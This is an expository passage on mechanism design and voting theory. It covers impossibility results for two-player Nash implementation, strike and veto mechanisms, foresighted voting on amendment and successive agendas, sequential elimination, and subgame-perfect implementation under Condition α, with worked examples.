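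Gibbard considered all the schemes in the first row grossly defective ways to make community decisions. That seems harsh for drawing a ballot at random, which gives every voter the same chance of deciding the outcome and never elects an alternative that everyone ranks below another. Its main defect is that it can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite, however much everyone likes it.

### Dividing goods between two people

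When people divide goods, each person's favourite outcome is to get everything, so unanimity places no restriction on the choice and the Pareto condition is needed instead. In the standard model, each person cares only about her own bundle, wants more of every good, and prefers mixed bundles to extreme ones.

Without the Pareto condition, strategy-proof trade is easy to arrange. Suppose Ann has apples, Ben has pears, and they may trade only one for one. Each names a quantity, and they trade the smaller of the two. If Ann wants to trade three apples and Ben wants to trade one pear, they trade one. Neither can gain by lying, since Ann can't make Ben trade more and Ben already gets the amount he wants. But the result is inefficient, because Ann would give slightly more than one apple for another pear, and Ben would trade a little more at that price.

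According to Maskin and Sjostrom, Zhou proved in 1991 that no better price-setting scheme can fix this. With two people and all the preferences the standard model allows, every rule that is strategy-proof and satisfies the Pareto condition is dictatorial, so one person gets everything. Hurwicz had shown in 1972 that, if the set of possible preferences is large enough, no such rule can guarantee that both people end up at least as well off as they started. Zhou's theorem holds even without requiring that guarantee. Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein found exceptions with three or more people in 1981, but Maskin and Sjostrom call them "not very attractive".

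Even when preferences are restricted, a rule that satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator may not be strategy-proof. Suppose there are two goods, and each person would want more of both if she became richer. Each possible division is a point in a rectangle, with person 1's bundle measured from the bottom left corner. The efficient divisions form a rising curve from that corner to the opposite one, so a fixed downward-sloping line through the rectangle crosses the curve once. The rule that selects this crossing point satisfies the Pareto condition, is monotonic and has no dictator. Maskin and Sjostrom note that a game can implement it in Nash equilibrium. But it isn't strategy-proof, because a person can usually move the crossing point along the line in her own favour by reporting different preferences.

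### Two people who know each other's preferences

This example suggests replacing strategy-proofness with a weaker requirement. A *social choice rule* returns one or more acceptable outcomes at each profile. A game *fully implements* the rule in Nash equilibrium if the equilibrium outcomes at every profile are exactly the ones the rule returns. A game can fully implement the rule that returns every outcome satisfying the weak Pareto condition when there are three or more players, but no game can do so for two players. Nor can any game fully implement another weakly Pareto rule for two players unless that rule has a dictator.

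Hurwicz and Schmeidler published this theorem in 1978, and Maskin proved it in a paper that circulated from 1977. It applies when the two players may have any strict rankings. Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof, which begins by supposing that a game fully implements a rule that satisfies the weak Pareto condition.

1. For every outcome a, at least one player can always reach a, whatever the other does. Suppose neither can. Then player 2 has a plan that keeps player 1 from reaching a, and player 1 has a plan that keeps player 2 from reaching it. Let them play these two plans against each other, and call the outcome x. If both rank a first and x second, neither can gain by changing plans, so x is an equilibrium outcome. But both prefer a, so the rule violates the weak Pareto condition.
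2. The same player can always reach every outcome. Suppose only player 1 can always reach a and only player 2 can always reach b. If player 1 ranks a first and player 2 ranks b first, at least one of them is dissatisfied with any outcome and can change it. The game then has no equilibrium, although the rule must return at least one outcome.
3. One player can therefore always reach any outcome, so she gets her favourite in every equilibrium.

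The proof works even with two outcomes. If two people disagree about a and b, a rule may reasonably accept either. But if a game has both as equilibrium outcomes whenever the two people disagree, it cannot also lead to their shared favourite whenever they agree.

The construction in step 1 can fail when there is a third player. Players 2 and 3 must then use their plans to stop player 1 from reaching *a*, while players 1 and 3 must use theirs to stop player 2, and these plans may require player 3 to do two different things at once. Maskin's *king-maker* game uses this freedom. Player 1 names one of the others as king, and the king chooses the outcome. The equilibrium outcomes are the favourites of the players other than player 1, so they all satisfy the Pareto condition under strict rankings, and no player is a dictator. With two players, player 1 can name only player 2, who becomes a dictator.

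The two-player theorem extends to a continuous range of outcomes. In *Compromise by "multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) consider policies on an interval and games in which small changes in the players' plans change the outcome only slightly. They prove that if such a game implements a Pareto rule in Nash equilibrium, the rule is dictatorial. Because preferences are now continuous, points near a are almost as good as a, so players can't rank a first and x second. Instead, the proof gives both players a narrow peak of utility around a and makes x the best outcome outside it. Neither player can reach any point near a, so x is still an equilibrium outcome.

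### Altruistic players

The two-player theorem assumes that players pursue their own interests. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) ask whether a designer could do better if players helped one another. They use *Berge equilibrium*, in which no player's opponents could make her better off by jointly changing their plans while she keeps hers. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both are worse off if both betray than if both cooperate, the Berge equilibrium is for both to cooperate.

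Savva and colleagues prove that when players can have any strict rankings, every weakly Pareto rule that a game can fully implement in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial, however many players there are. Cooperation within a game therefore does not make institutions easier to design. The king-maker rule shows how altruism gets in the way of implementation. Suppose that, from best to worst, player 1 ranks the outcomes a c b, player 2 ranks them a b c and player 3 ranks them b c a. The rule accepts a and b, the favourites of players 2 and 3, so a game that implements it must have an equilibrium for each.

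Suppose player 1 uses her plan from the equilibrium that produces b, and player 3 uses his plan from the one that produces a. In the first equilibrium, nothing the others could do would give player 1 anything better than b. Since b is her last choice, the outcome must be b. By the same argument, the outcome must be a, because a is player 3's last choice, but it can't be both a and b.

Savva and colleagues also show that any rule a game can implement in Berge equilibrium can be implemented in Nash equilibrium, and that the reverse is true for two players. In larger groups, this kind of altruism therefore only reduces what a designer can achieve. Restricting preferences can help. If people are choosing partners and everyone's worst outcome is being single, a game can implement the set of stable matchings, in which no two people would rather be with each other than with their assigned partners.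 The result assumes a demanding form of altruism, in which all of a player's opponents coordinate on her behalf, and milder concern for others may have different effects.

### Random strikes

Randomization is a better way around the two-player theorem, even if it never affects the outcome in equilibrium. In *A solution to the two-person implementation problem*, Laslier, Núñez and Sanver (2021) propose *strike mechanisms*. Each player simultaneously vetoes a fixed number of alternatives, and a random draw selects the winner from those that remain.

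Suppose there are three alternatives and each player has one veto. If player 1 ranks a b c and player 2 ranks c b a, the only equilibrium has each player veto her last choice, which leaves b. If player 2 instead ranks b a c, there are two equilibria. In one, player 1 vetoes b and player 2 vetoes c, which leaves a. In the other, player 1 vetoes c and player 2 vetoes a, which leaves b. In this case c, which both players rank last, can't win in equilibrium.

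The lottery removes the bad equilibrium in step 1 of the impossibility proof. Suppose both players rank a b c, but both veto a. Neither can bring a back alone. If the rule always chose the earliest remaining letter, b would win and neither player could gain by changing her veto, although both would prefer a. With a random draw, b and c are equally likely. Either player could do better by vetoing c instead, which would leave only b, so vetoing a together is no longer an equilibrium.

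Laslier and colleagues prove that these mechanisms always select a single alternative with certainty in equilibrium, under a weak condition on how strict preferences over alternatives extend to lotteries. The rules these mechanisms implement are called Pareto-and-veto rules. Under mild assumptions about the range of possible preferences over lotteries, these are the only Pareto rules that any two-person game can implement in Nash equilibrium.

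*Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting* (2015) had used lotteries for a similar purpose. In ordinary approval voting, voters may approve any number of alternatives, and some equilibria can be inefficient. The paper's variant for two players with expected-utility preferences always has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes her vote, and all such equilibria are at least approximately efficient.

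The veto method also works for larger committees. Kirneva and Núñez (2021) show in *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes* that with three or more voters and one fewer veto than there are alternatives, no two voters veto the same alternative in equilibrium. Exactly one alternative remains, and it satisfies the Pareto condition. The committee could also reach this outcome if the voters took turns, in some order, striking out the remaining alternative they liked least. No group can profitably change its votes together unless some members would then want to break the new agreement.

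The method relies on players knowing one another's preferences well enough to coordinate their vetoes, which Kirneva and Núñez consider reasonable for small committees. In the example where player 1 ranks a b c and player 2 ranks b a c, each player must know the other's preferences and also guess correctly which of the two equilibria the other has in mind. If player 1 vetoes b hoping to get a, and player 2 vetoes a hoping to get b, the outcome is c, which both rank last.

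## Voting in rounds with foresight

Voters who know one another's rankings can avoid the coordination problem of simultaneous vetoes by taking yes-or-no decisions one at a time. Only two outcomes remain at the last vote, so everyone votes for the one she prefers, and everyone can predict which will win. The vote before it is then a choice between two predictable outcomes, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier vote, back to the first. Farquharson called this *sophisticated voting* in *Theory of Voting* (1969). The argument assumes an odd number of voters with strict rankings, which rules out ties.

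Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, illustrates the idea with a simplified account of a 1950s bill in the United States Congress. The bill offered federal aid to schools, and Representative Powell proposed an amendment that would deny the aid to states with segregated schools. Congress voted first on the amendment and then on the bill. Any two of these three groups formed a majority:

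| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

If everyone votes honestly, Northern Democrats and Republicans pass the amendment, Southern Democrats and Republicans then defeat the amended bill, and there is no aid. This is what happened. With foresight, Northern Democrats would have realised that the amended bill would fail but the original would pass. They would have voted against the amendment, although they liked it, and got their second choice instead of their third. Miller notes that such a vote might have angered their constituents.

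Knowing the others' rankings is not quite enough when votes are simultaneous. As in the sealed plurality vote described earlier, three voters can be in equilibrium while all voting for an outcome that none of them wants. Farquharson excluded such equilibria by discarding every plan that never does better than some other plan and sometimes does worse, then repeating the process with the remaining plans. Miller reports that this method gives the same outcomes as reasoning back from the last vote.

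Moulin (1979), in *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes*, generalised the method beyond yes-or-no votes. In the king-maker game, for instance, player 1 names another player as king, and the king chooses the outcome. A king's only sensible plan is to choose his own favourite. Once the kings' other plans are eliminated, player 1 should name the king whose favourite she prefers. Moulin presents dominance solvability as a weaker form of strategy-proofness, under which a voter may have to work out what others will do before she knows her own best plan. One of these schemes, voting by elimination, treats all voters alike and always satisfies the Pareto condition.

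### Agendas and the top cycle

An *agenda* is a sequence of yes-or-no majority votes that ends with a single alternative. Farquharson distinguished two main types. In a *successive agenda*, the voters consider one alternative at a time and adopt the first to win a majority. If they reject all but the last, it wins. In an *amendment agenda*, the voters choose between two alternatives, then between the winner and a third, and so on through the list. The school-aid votes formed an amendment agenda with "no bill" last.

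Successive agendas are more common in continental Europe and Latin America, and amendment agendas in English-speaking countries. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (Horan, 2021) shows that many legislatures combine the two. For example, when members of Congress propose two incompatible amendments to a bill, they vote on the second only if the first fails, and then choose between the resulting bill and the status quo.

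One alternative *beats* another if a majority prefers it. A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats all the others. The *top cycle* is the smallest set of alternatives in which each member beats every alternative outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle. In the 17-voter electorate, majority preferences form a cycle, so all three candidates are in the top cycle.

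Under any agenda that gives every alternative some path to victory, voters with foresight choose a member of the top cycle. For any member t, some sequence of votes ends with t. We can work back from that end to the first vote, tracking the outcome voters would predict at each point. The prediction starts as t and changes only when the other option in a vote leads to an outcome that beats it. Only a member of the top cycle can beat another member, so the prediction at the first vote is also a member.

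With at least three voters, no voter is a dictator under such an agenda. If everyone except one person ranks x first, x is the Condorcet winner and wins however that person votes.

### When everyone prefers a to d

Belonging to the top cycle does not guarantee that an outcome satisfies the Pareto condition. Suppose voter 1 ranks four alternatives b a d c, voter 2 ranks them a d c b, and voter 3 ranks them c b a d. Everyone prefers a to d. The majority preferences are:

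| Pair | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | b | 2–1 |
| a and c | a | 2–1 |
| a and d | a | 3–0 |
| b and c | c | 2–1 |
| b and d | b | 2–1 |
| c and d | d | 2–1 |

Since d beats c, c beats b, b beats a and a beats d, all four are in the top cycle.

Suppose three voters use a successive agenda. They vote first on whether to adopt d, then, if they reject it, on whether to adopt c, and finally, if they reject both, between a and b. At the last vote, b would win. Voters 2 and 3 prefer c to b, so they would adopt c at the second vote. Voters 1 and 2 prefer d to c, so they adopt d at the first. All three prefer a to d. They could promise one another to reject d and c and then choose a, but at the last vote voters 1 and 3 would break the promise and choose b.

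In one amendment agenda, a faces b, the winner faces c, and the winner of that vote faces d. If everyone votes honestly, b beats a, c beats b, and d beats c. Voters with foresight know that d would beat c but lose to a or b, so a second-round vote for c is in effect a vote for d. When b faces c, voter 3 therefore votes for b instead of her favourite, c. If a had won the first round, everyone would have voted for a against c. The first vote therefore decides between a and b, and b wins.

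| Agenda | Winner if all vote honestly | Winner with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Successive: d, then c, then a against b | b | d |
| Amendment: a against b, then c, then d | d | b |

An honest voter in the successive agenda supports a proposal only if it is her favourite among the alternatives left. Miller shows that a successive agenda with foresight gives the same result as an amendment agenda with honest votes and the opposite order. Under the amendment agenda, foresight prevents voters from electing an alternative that they all like less than another one, but under the successive agenda it can cause this outcome. *Paradoxes of voting* (Fishburn, 1974) had already included the election of such an alternative by a sequence of majority votes among five paradoxes.

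This failure requires at least four alternatives. Suppose there are three and everyone prefers x to y. If y beats z, the majority that prefers y to z also prefers x to z, so x beats both and is the only member of the top cycle. If y doesn't beat z, y beats nothing and is not in the top cycle.

### Why the 1973 theorem still holds

Each agenda defines a social choice function that assigns to every profile the outcome of voting with foresight. This function is onto and has no dictator, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it cannot be strategy-proof. Suppose officials ask the three voters for their rankings and work out the result of voting with foresight under the amendment agenda. Honest reports give b, which voter 2 ranks last. If she swaps her second and third choices, reporting a c d b instead of a d c b, then c appears to beat d. The officials conclude that b would lose to c in the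 second round, whereas a would beat c and then d. The first vote becomes a choice between a and c, and a, voter 2's favourite, wins.

She can't do this in the actual votes, because the others know her true ranking. Whatever she says beforehand, they expect her to prefer d to c at the end. Because they already know her ranking, the voting rule doesn't have to give her an incentive to report it honestly, as a strategy-proof rule would.

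The players' plans therefore depend on one another's preferences, which an ex post equilibrium does not allow. Voter 3 votes for b against c because voter 2 would help d beat c. If voter 2 instead ranked the alternatives a c d b, c would beat d, and voter 3 should vote for c.

### Why foresighted amendment voting satisfies the Pareto condition

Miller credits Shepsle and Weingast with a quick way to find the foresighted winner of an amendment agenda. One starts a list with the last alternative in the voting order and works backwards, adding each alternative that beats everything already on the list. The last one added wins. This works because an alternative that survives to some round can win only if it beats every outcome that would follow from its losing in that round or a later one, and these are the outcomes on the list.

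In the example, the list starts with d. Since c loses to d, it stays off. Then b beats d and joins the list, and a stays off because it loses to b, so b wins.

Suppose the method elects y although everyone prefers x to y. Because y joined the list last, it beats everything else on it, so x is not on the list. The majority that prefers y to any other option on the list also prefers x to that option. So x beats everything on the list, including y, and would have joined when its turn came. This contradiction shows that the winner always satisfies the Pareto condition.

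The proof uses only the fact that x *covers* y, meaning that x beats y and everything that y beats. No covered alternative can win an amendment agenda with foresight, even if some voters prefer it to the alternative that covers it. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks 1985) identifies exactly which alternatives can win for some voting order. They are the ones that can come last on a list where each alternative beats all those before it and no other alternative beats everything on the list.

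In the example, a covers d, so d can't win under any order. Whoever sets the order can make any of the other three win. For instance, the order b, a, d, c elects a, and the order a, d, c, b elects c.

Foresight reverses the effect of the voting order. When voters are honest, an amendment vote favours late entrants because they have fewer rivals to beat. When voters have foresight, the last alternative wins only if it beats all the others. Horan finds that this disadvantage distinguishes the two classic formats, amendment and successive agendas, from other common legislative agendas. In every set of alternatives, an amendment agenda has one that can win only if it is the Condorcet winner, and a successive agenda has two. Although agendas treat all voters alike, none can do the same for three or more alternatives.

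### Which rules agendas can produce

An agenda can contain the same alternative at many points, so a designer has far more options than the two classic formats allow. In *Small Binary Voting Trees*, Trick describes such agendas as trees with an alternative at the end of each branch and asks which rules they can produce.

With three alternatives, voting trees can produce every rule that chooses from the top cycle, a result Trick credits to Herrero and Srivastava. There is no Condorcet winner only when a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, or when all three results are reversed. A rule may choose any of the three alternatives in each of these two cycles, so there are nine rules. The successive agenda that considers a first chooses a in both cycles. The amendment agenda that puts b against c and then brings in a chooses the loser of b against c, just as the original school-aid bill would have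 won although a majority preferred the amended version. A somewhat larger tree chooses the winner of b against c. Relabelling the alternatives gives the other six rules.

With four alternatives, there are many rules that no agenda can produce. In the example, a and d are next to each other in every ranking, so b beats both and both beat c. If two voters swap a and d, then d beats a and no other majority changes. There are 16 ways to choose one winner before the swap and one after it, but an agenda can produce only the five in which the winner stays the same or changes from a to d.

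This is because voters work back from the end of the tree. Each branch ends in a fixed alternative, so the predicted outcomes before and after the swap start out the same. They can first differ only at a vote between a and d, which a wins before the swap and d wins after it. Further back in the tree, b defeats either prediction and c defeats neither. So no agenda can elect d in the original profile and a after two voters have moved d up.

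Srivastava and Trick (1996) worked out which combinations of winners are possible for any two patterns of majority preference. They conjectured that if a rule's winners form a possible combination for every pair of patterns, some agenda produces that rule. Trick later tested the conjecture by computer on parts of the four-alternative case. For the eight patterns in which one alternative loses to all the others and the rest form a cycle, the search found agendas for all 6,561 rules. Some of these agendas had 16 branch ends.

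Horan, in *Implementation by Agenda Voting*, proved that passing the test for every pair is necessary and sufficient. The proof joins existing agendas with one more vote at the start and shows that repeating this step eventually produces every rule that passes. Trick had calculated that, for four alternatives, the condition allows 5¹² × 3⁸ (about 1.6 trillion) rules, fewer than one in a million of those that choose from the top cycle.

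The majority votes need not be simultaneous. In 1993 Dutta and Sen proved that a game solved by backward induction can implement any rule of this kind. In their game one player moves at a time, and a move often consists of choosing who moves next. *A social choice function implementable via backward induction* (Coughlan and Le Breton, 1999) starts from their theorem.

A public roll call shows why this is possible. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, and x can still win if every member of that majority who has not yet voted chooses x. Each of them can keep a win for x possible by voting for it, however the opponents vote. Reasoning back from the last voter then shows that x wins, without discarding dominated plans.

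Coughlan and Le Breton also let the voters use an amendment agenda to choose the order of a second amendment agenda, and so on. With enough of these layers, the winner is an alternative that remains after covered alternatives are repeatedly removed. General staged games, including those with simultaneous moves, can implement more rules than agendas can.

### Votes on many issues

A council that votes on ten projects in turn has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. Xia, Conitzer and Lang, in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, assume that everyone knows everyone's ranking of all the outcomes and votes with foresight. For 201 or more voters, they construct a profile in which every voter ranks the winner among her last seven outcomes, and the same 960 or more outcomes are better than the winner for every voter.

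The result can be this bad because the winner has to beat only ten other outcomes, one for each project. Each is the outcome that would have followed if the council had decided that project the other way. The voters never compare the winner with most of the remaining outcomes.

These ten comparisons also limit how bad the result can be. For each of the ten rivals, a majority of voters prefers the winner, so voters on average rank more than five rivals below the winner. At least one voter must therefore rank six or more outcomes below the winner, and in the constructed profile no voter ranks more than six below it.

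Changing the order of the projects may not help. Xia and colleagues construct another profile, with at least 2,048 voters, in which the same outcome wins under every order and every voter ranks it among her 12 least preferred outcomes.

Some restrictions on preferences help more than others. The table gives the worst case for ten projects, measured by how far above last place the most satisfied voter ranks the winner.

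| Voters' preferences | With foresight | Honest votes |
|---|---|---|
| Any strict ranking | 7th from the bottom | Not always defined |
| View of each project depends only on earlier decisions | 7th to 10th | 32nd to 64th |
| Separable | 32nd to 64th | 32nd to 64th |
| As in the second row, and earlier projects always matter more | 769th | 769th |

The second row shows that foresight itself can do harm. If preferences are separable, foresight makes no difference, because today's vote cannot change what the majority will want on the remaining projects. So the three councillors who each wanted a different building would still build nothing, even if they voted on the projects in turn and knew one another's preferences. Only the last restriction prevents very bad outcomes, and it requires all members to rank the projects in the same order of importance and the council to vote on them in that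 order.

### Eliminating candidates one at a time

Voters can also use foresight in elections with several candidates that aren't split into yes-or-no questions. In *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2005) study a procedure in which everyone votes for one candidate in each round and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, until one is left. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, from best to worst, y x z w, z x y w and w x z y. Everyone ranks x second, and x beats each of the others two to one in a head-to-head vote. If everyone votes honestly, x gets no votes in the first round and drops out.

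With foresight, x wins. If x dropped out, z would win, since z beats both y and w. If y, z or w dropped out instead, x would win. The first and third voters prefer x to z, so they vote for x in the first round and keep x in the race.

The general result requires only a voting rule under which a majority acting together can always save a candidate from elimination in the current round. In *Multi-stage voting, sequential elimination and Condorcet consistency* (2009), Bag and colleagues assume that voters avoid dominated votes in every round and that their votes depend only on which candidates are left. If there is a Condorcet winner, it then wins in every equilibrium. Otherwise, the winner belongs to the top cycle. With three candidates, this means the winner satisfies the Pareto condition, but with four or more the top cycle can include a Pareto-dominated alternative like d.

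Both the repeated ballots and the removal of one candidate at a time matter. If the same three voters submitted full rankings once, before the first elimination, honest rankings could be an equilibrium in which x drops out first. When voters have foresight, a Condorcet winner can also lose in a two-round runoff, which removes all but two candidates at once, or in a procedure that stops as soon as someone wins a majority of the votes. *Selecting the Condorcet Winner* reaches similar conclusions about plurality and approval voting, and proposes two other multi-stage rules for which, under mild conditions, the Condorcet winner is the only equilibrium outcome.

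The International Olympic Committee chose the host of the 2012 Games by eliminating cities in rounds. Madrid received 32 votes in the second round but was eliminated in the third with 31, although one fewer city was competing. Newspapers concluded that some members had changed their minds. Bag and colleagues point out that members with fixed preferences could have produced the same totals by voting strategically.

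## Implementation in subgame-perfect equilibrium since 1988

The voting procedures described so far only let players vote for outcomes. A staged game can also let one player accuse another of misrepresenting her preferences, and then offer the accused a choice that shows whether the accusation is true. In *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988), Moore and Repullo built such games and showed that they can implement almost any social choice function, including many that are not strategy-proof, if people know one another's preferences and can make payments.

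### Excluding bad equilibria

Under a strategy-proof rule, honest reporting is a dominant strategy, so players need to know nothing about one another. Full implementation, the requirement in the two-player Nash theorem, allows players to use what they know about one another and doesn't require honest reports, but every equilibrium must lead to an outcome that the rule prescribes.

The hard part is ruling out equilibria that give the wrong outcome. Suppose everyone except the designer knows the whole profile, and she asks each person to report it. If all the reports agree, she applies the social choice function to them. If they disagree, she imposes an outcome that everybody dislikes. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because a lone dissenter would cause the bad outcome. But agreeing on any false profile is an equilibrium for the same reason, and the players may prefer it. Moore and Repullo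 give the example of a manager who wants a team to work hard when its members would rather shirk.

*Subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes some of these unwanted equilibria by requiring the players' plans to remain best replies from every point of the game onward, including points that the game never reaches if everyone follows the plans. This rules out *empty threats*, which are moves that a player plans but would not want to make if the time came. When players move one at a time, backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibria.

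### Announce, challenge, choose

In a numerical version of Moore and Repullo's first example, two traders, Ann and Ben, are dividing ten apples and ten pears. In state C, each values a bundle at the number of apples times the number of pears. In state L, they care only about matched pairs of an apple and a pear, so a bundle is worth the smaller of the two numbers. Both will know the state, but a court will not. They have agreed that Ann should get six of each fruit in state C and five of each in state L. The game also uses two other divisions, x and y.

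| Division | Ann's apples and pears | Ben's apples and pears | Worth to Ann and Ben in state C | Worth to Ann and Ben in state L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed for C | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 36 and 16 | 6 and 4 |
| Agreed for L | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 25 and 25 | 5 and 5 |
| x | 3 and 9 | 7 and 1 | 27 and 7 | 3 and 1 |
| y | 4 and 4 | 6 and 6 | 16 and 36 | 4 and 6 |

Ann would like to claim that the state is C whatever the truth. The game has three stages:

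1. Ann announces a state. If she announces L, they adopt the division for L and stop.
2. If she announces C, Ben can agree, and they adopt the division for C. Or he can challenge her.
3. If Ben challenges, Ann chooses between x and y.

Suppose the true state is L. If Ann falsely claimed that it was C and Ben challenged her, she would choose y, which is worth 4 to her, over x, which is worth 3. Ben would then get 6 instead of 4, so he would challenge the claim. Ann foresees this and announces L, which gives her 5 instead of 4.

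Now suppose the true state is C. After a challenge, Ann would choose x, worth 27 to her, over y, worth 16. Ben would then get 7 instead of 16, so he doesn't challenge, and Ann can safely announce C.

State L would have a second equilibrium if empty threats were allowed. Ann announces C and plans to choose x if Ben challenges. If Ben expects this, he agrees, because a challenge would leave him with 1 instead of 4. Ann gets 6, and neither can gain by changing plans alone. But if Ben did challenge, Ann would do better to choose y, so her threat is empty and subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium.

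No game can fully implement this agreement in Nash equilibrium, because the agreement isn't monotonic. Any bundle with more than six matched pairs has a product above 36, so any bundle Ann prefers to her six of each in state L is one she also prefers in state C. The same is true of Ben and his four of each. A monotonic rule would therefore choose the same division in state L as in state C, and the agreement doesn't.

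### What money makes possible

Moore and Repullo's general result applies to groups of three or more people with a divisible private good, such as money, that everyone wants more of. Under mild further assumptions, a game with at most three stages can fully implement any social choice function in subgame-perfect equilibrium. The result also holds for two people if the designer can threaten to destroy some of the good.

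Moore and Repullo admit that their general game is unrealistic. In its first stage, each player names a profile, an outcome and a whole number. If everyone names the same profile and an outcome that the rule prescribes for it, the game ends with that outcome. If one player disagrees about the profile, the game may go on to test the claim, much as Ann's choice between x and y tests Ben's challenge. If the disagreement is wider, whoever named the highest number chooses the outcome. This can't be an equilibrium, because the players who don't get to choose would all want to have named a higher number. This device, an *integer game*, gets rid of unwanted equilibria, but a real committee is unlikely to adopt it.

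A much simpler game works if each additional dollar is always worth the same to a person. The players take turns announcing their own preferences, and another player may challenge each announcement. A challenged player pays a large fine and chooses between two options, which the designer picked so that her choice reveals whether the challenge was justified. The challenger receives the fine if it was, and otherwise pays a fine too. With three or more players, it is enough that each player's preferences are known to one other player, who need not be the same person in each case.

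Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, illustrate the idea with a sale. A good is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing to produce. The buyer and seller will both learn which it is, but a court can't, so a contract can't simply set the price equal to the good's worth. It can, however, commit them to a game. The buyer states what the good is worth. If he says 14, he pays 14. If he says 10, the seller can accept 10 or challenge him. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If he does, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, the seller pays 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

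Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer says 10. After a challenge he would buy, because a gain of 8 is better than an even chance of 14. The seller would get 15 by challenging and 10 by accepting, so she challenges. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, but he would have got 0 by telling the truth. If the good is worth 10 instead, he would refuse the offer, since an even chance of 10 is better than a gain of 4. The seller would then expect to lose 4 by challenging, so she accepts the price of 10.

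### Condition α

Elections seldom allow payments, and without them staged games cannot implement every rule. Suppose a rule selects a at profile P but not at profile Q. A game that implements the rule has an equilibrium that leads to a at P, and at Q someone must have a reason to depart from it. In 1990 the economists Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen extended Moore and Repullo's analysis of what this requires. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, sets out their answer, *Condition α*. There must be a chain of outcomes starting with a, and a player for each step of the chain, such that:

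- at P, each player finds the outcome at the start of her step at least as good as the one at the end of it;
- at Q, the player at the last step strictly prefers the outcome at its end;
- at Q, no player's favourite among all the game's possible outcomes is the one at the start of her step.

A fourth part matters only if rankings can have ties.

For Ann and Ben, the chain from state C to state L consists of the division agreed for C, then x, then y. In state C, Ben prefers the agreed division to x, and Ann prefers x to y. In state L, Ann prefers y to x. In a single-step chain, someone's preference between a and another outcome must have reversed, as monotonicity requires. A longer chain allows the reversal to involve two other outcomes, which is why staged games can implement more rules than one-round games can in Nash equilibrium.

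The same thing happens with the top cycle in a vote among three people.

| Voter | Ranking at P | Ranking at Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c | a b c |
| 2 | b c a | c b a |
| 3 | c a b | c a b |

At P, majority preferences form a cycle, so the top cycle contains all three alternatives. At Q, c beats both others and is the only member of the top cycle. Only voter 2 has changed her ranking, and she ranks a last at both P and Q, so a has not fallen in any voter's ranking. The top cycle is therefore not monotonic. But Condition α allows the chain a, b, c, in which voter 3 takes the first step and voter 2 the second.

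A short game shows how the chain distinguishes the two profiles. Voter 3 can choose a or let voter 2 choose between b and c. At P, voter 2 would choose b, so voter 3 chooses a. At Q, voter 2 would choose c, so voter 3 lets voter 2 choose. This game doesn't implement the top cycle by itself, since it yields b at neither profile, but a larger game can use the same choices to test whether the profile is P.

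Abreu and Sen proved that every rule a staged game can implement satisfies Condition α. For three or more players, they also proved the converse for rules with *no veto power*, meaning rules that select any outcome ranked first by all players or all but one. Vartiainen closed the gap between these results for strict rankings by proving that a staged game can fully implement a rule exactly when the rule satisfies Condition α and unanimity. If every alternative wins at some profile, Condition α alone is enough.

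When voters can be indifferent between alternatives, implementation requires a further condition. In Vartiainen's example, voters 1 and 2 rank a and b joint first at both profiles, so only voter 3 could want to deviate from an equilibrium that leads to a. The best she can get by deviating is b, and the other two are content with b, so b becomes an equilibrium outcome even though the rule in the example, a Borda count, selects c.

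### Which voting rules pass

Vartiainen (2006), in *Subgame perfect implementation of voting rules via randomized mechanisms*, found a test much simpler than checking every possible chain, for staged games that may threaten players with lotteries. It applies when there are three or more voters with strict rankings and every alternative can win under the rule. Such a game can implement the rule if and only if, whenever the rule selects a at preference profile P but not at profile Q, some voter neither ranks a last at P nor first at Q.

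To see why such a voter is necessary, suppose there is none and an equilibrium at P leads to a. At Q, voters who rank a first have no reason to deviate. The others ranked a last at P, so they would have deviated there if doing so had led to any other outcome. Their deviations must therefore also lead to a. The same argument applies to each later move, so a is still an equilibrium outcome at Q.

If there is such a voter, i, lotteries provide the missing chain. Some voter j must prefer c to b at P and b to c at Q, for some alternatives b and c. The game lets voter i give up a for a lottery that nearly always yields her last choice at P but gives every other alternative a small chance. At P she would keep a. If she gives it up, voter j can move a little of the probability from c to b, which he would do at Q but not at P.

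Both the top cycle and the uncovered set (the alternatives that no other alternative covers) pass the test. The uncovered set satisfies the Pareto condition but the top cycle may not, so a rule does not have to satisfy that condition for a staged game to implement it.

More generally, when the number of voters is odd, a rule passes if it always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one and never selects an alternative that a majority ranks last. Suppose every voter either ranks a last at P or ranks it first at Q. If the rule selects a at P, fewer than half the voters rank it last there, so more than half rank it first at Q. Then a is the Condorcet winner at Q, so the rule selects it there too.

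Borda's rule fails the test, and so does Copeland's, which selects the alternatives that beat the most others. If two voters rank a b c and two rank c b a, all the majority votes are ties and each alternative has four Borda points, so both rules select all three. If the second pair switch to c a b, then a beats b and has six points to c's four, so both rules select only a. But the first pair ranked c last before the switch, and the second pair rank it first after it, so no voter meets the requirement.

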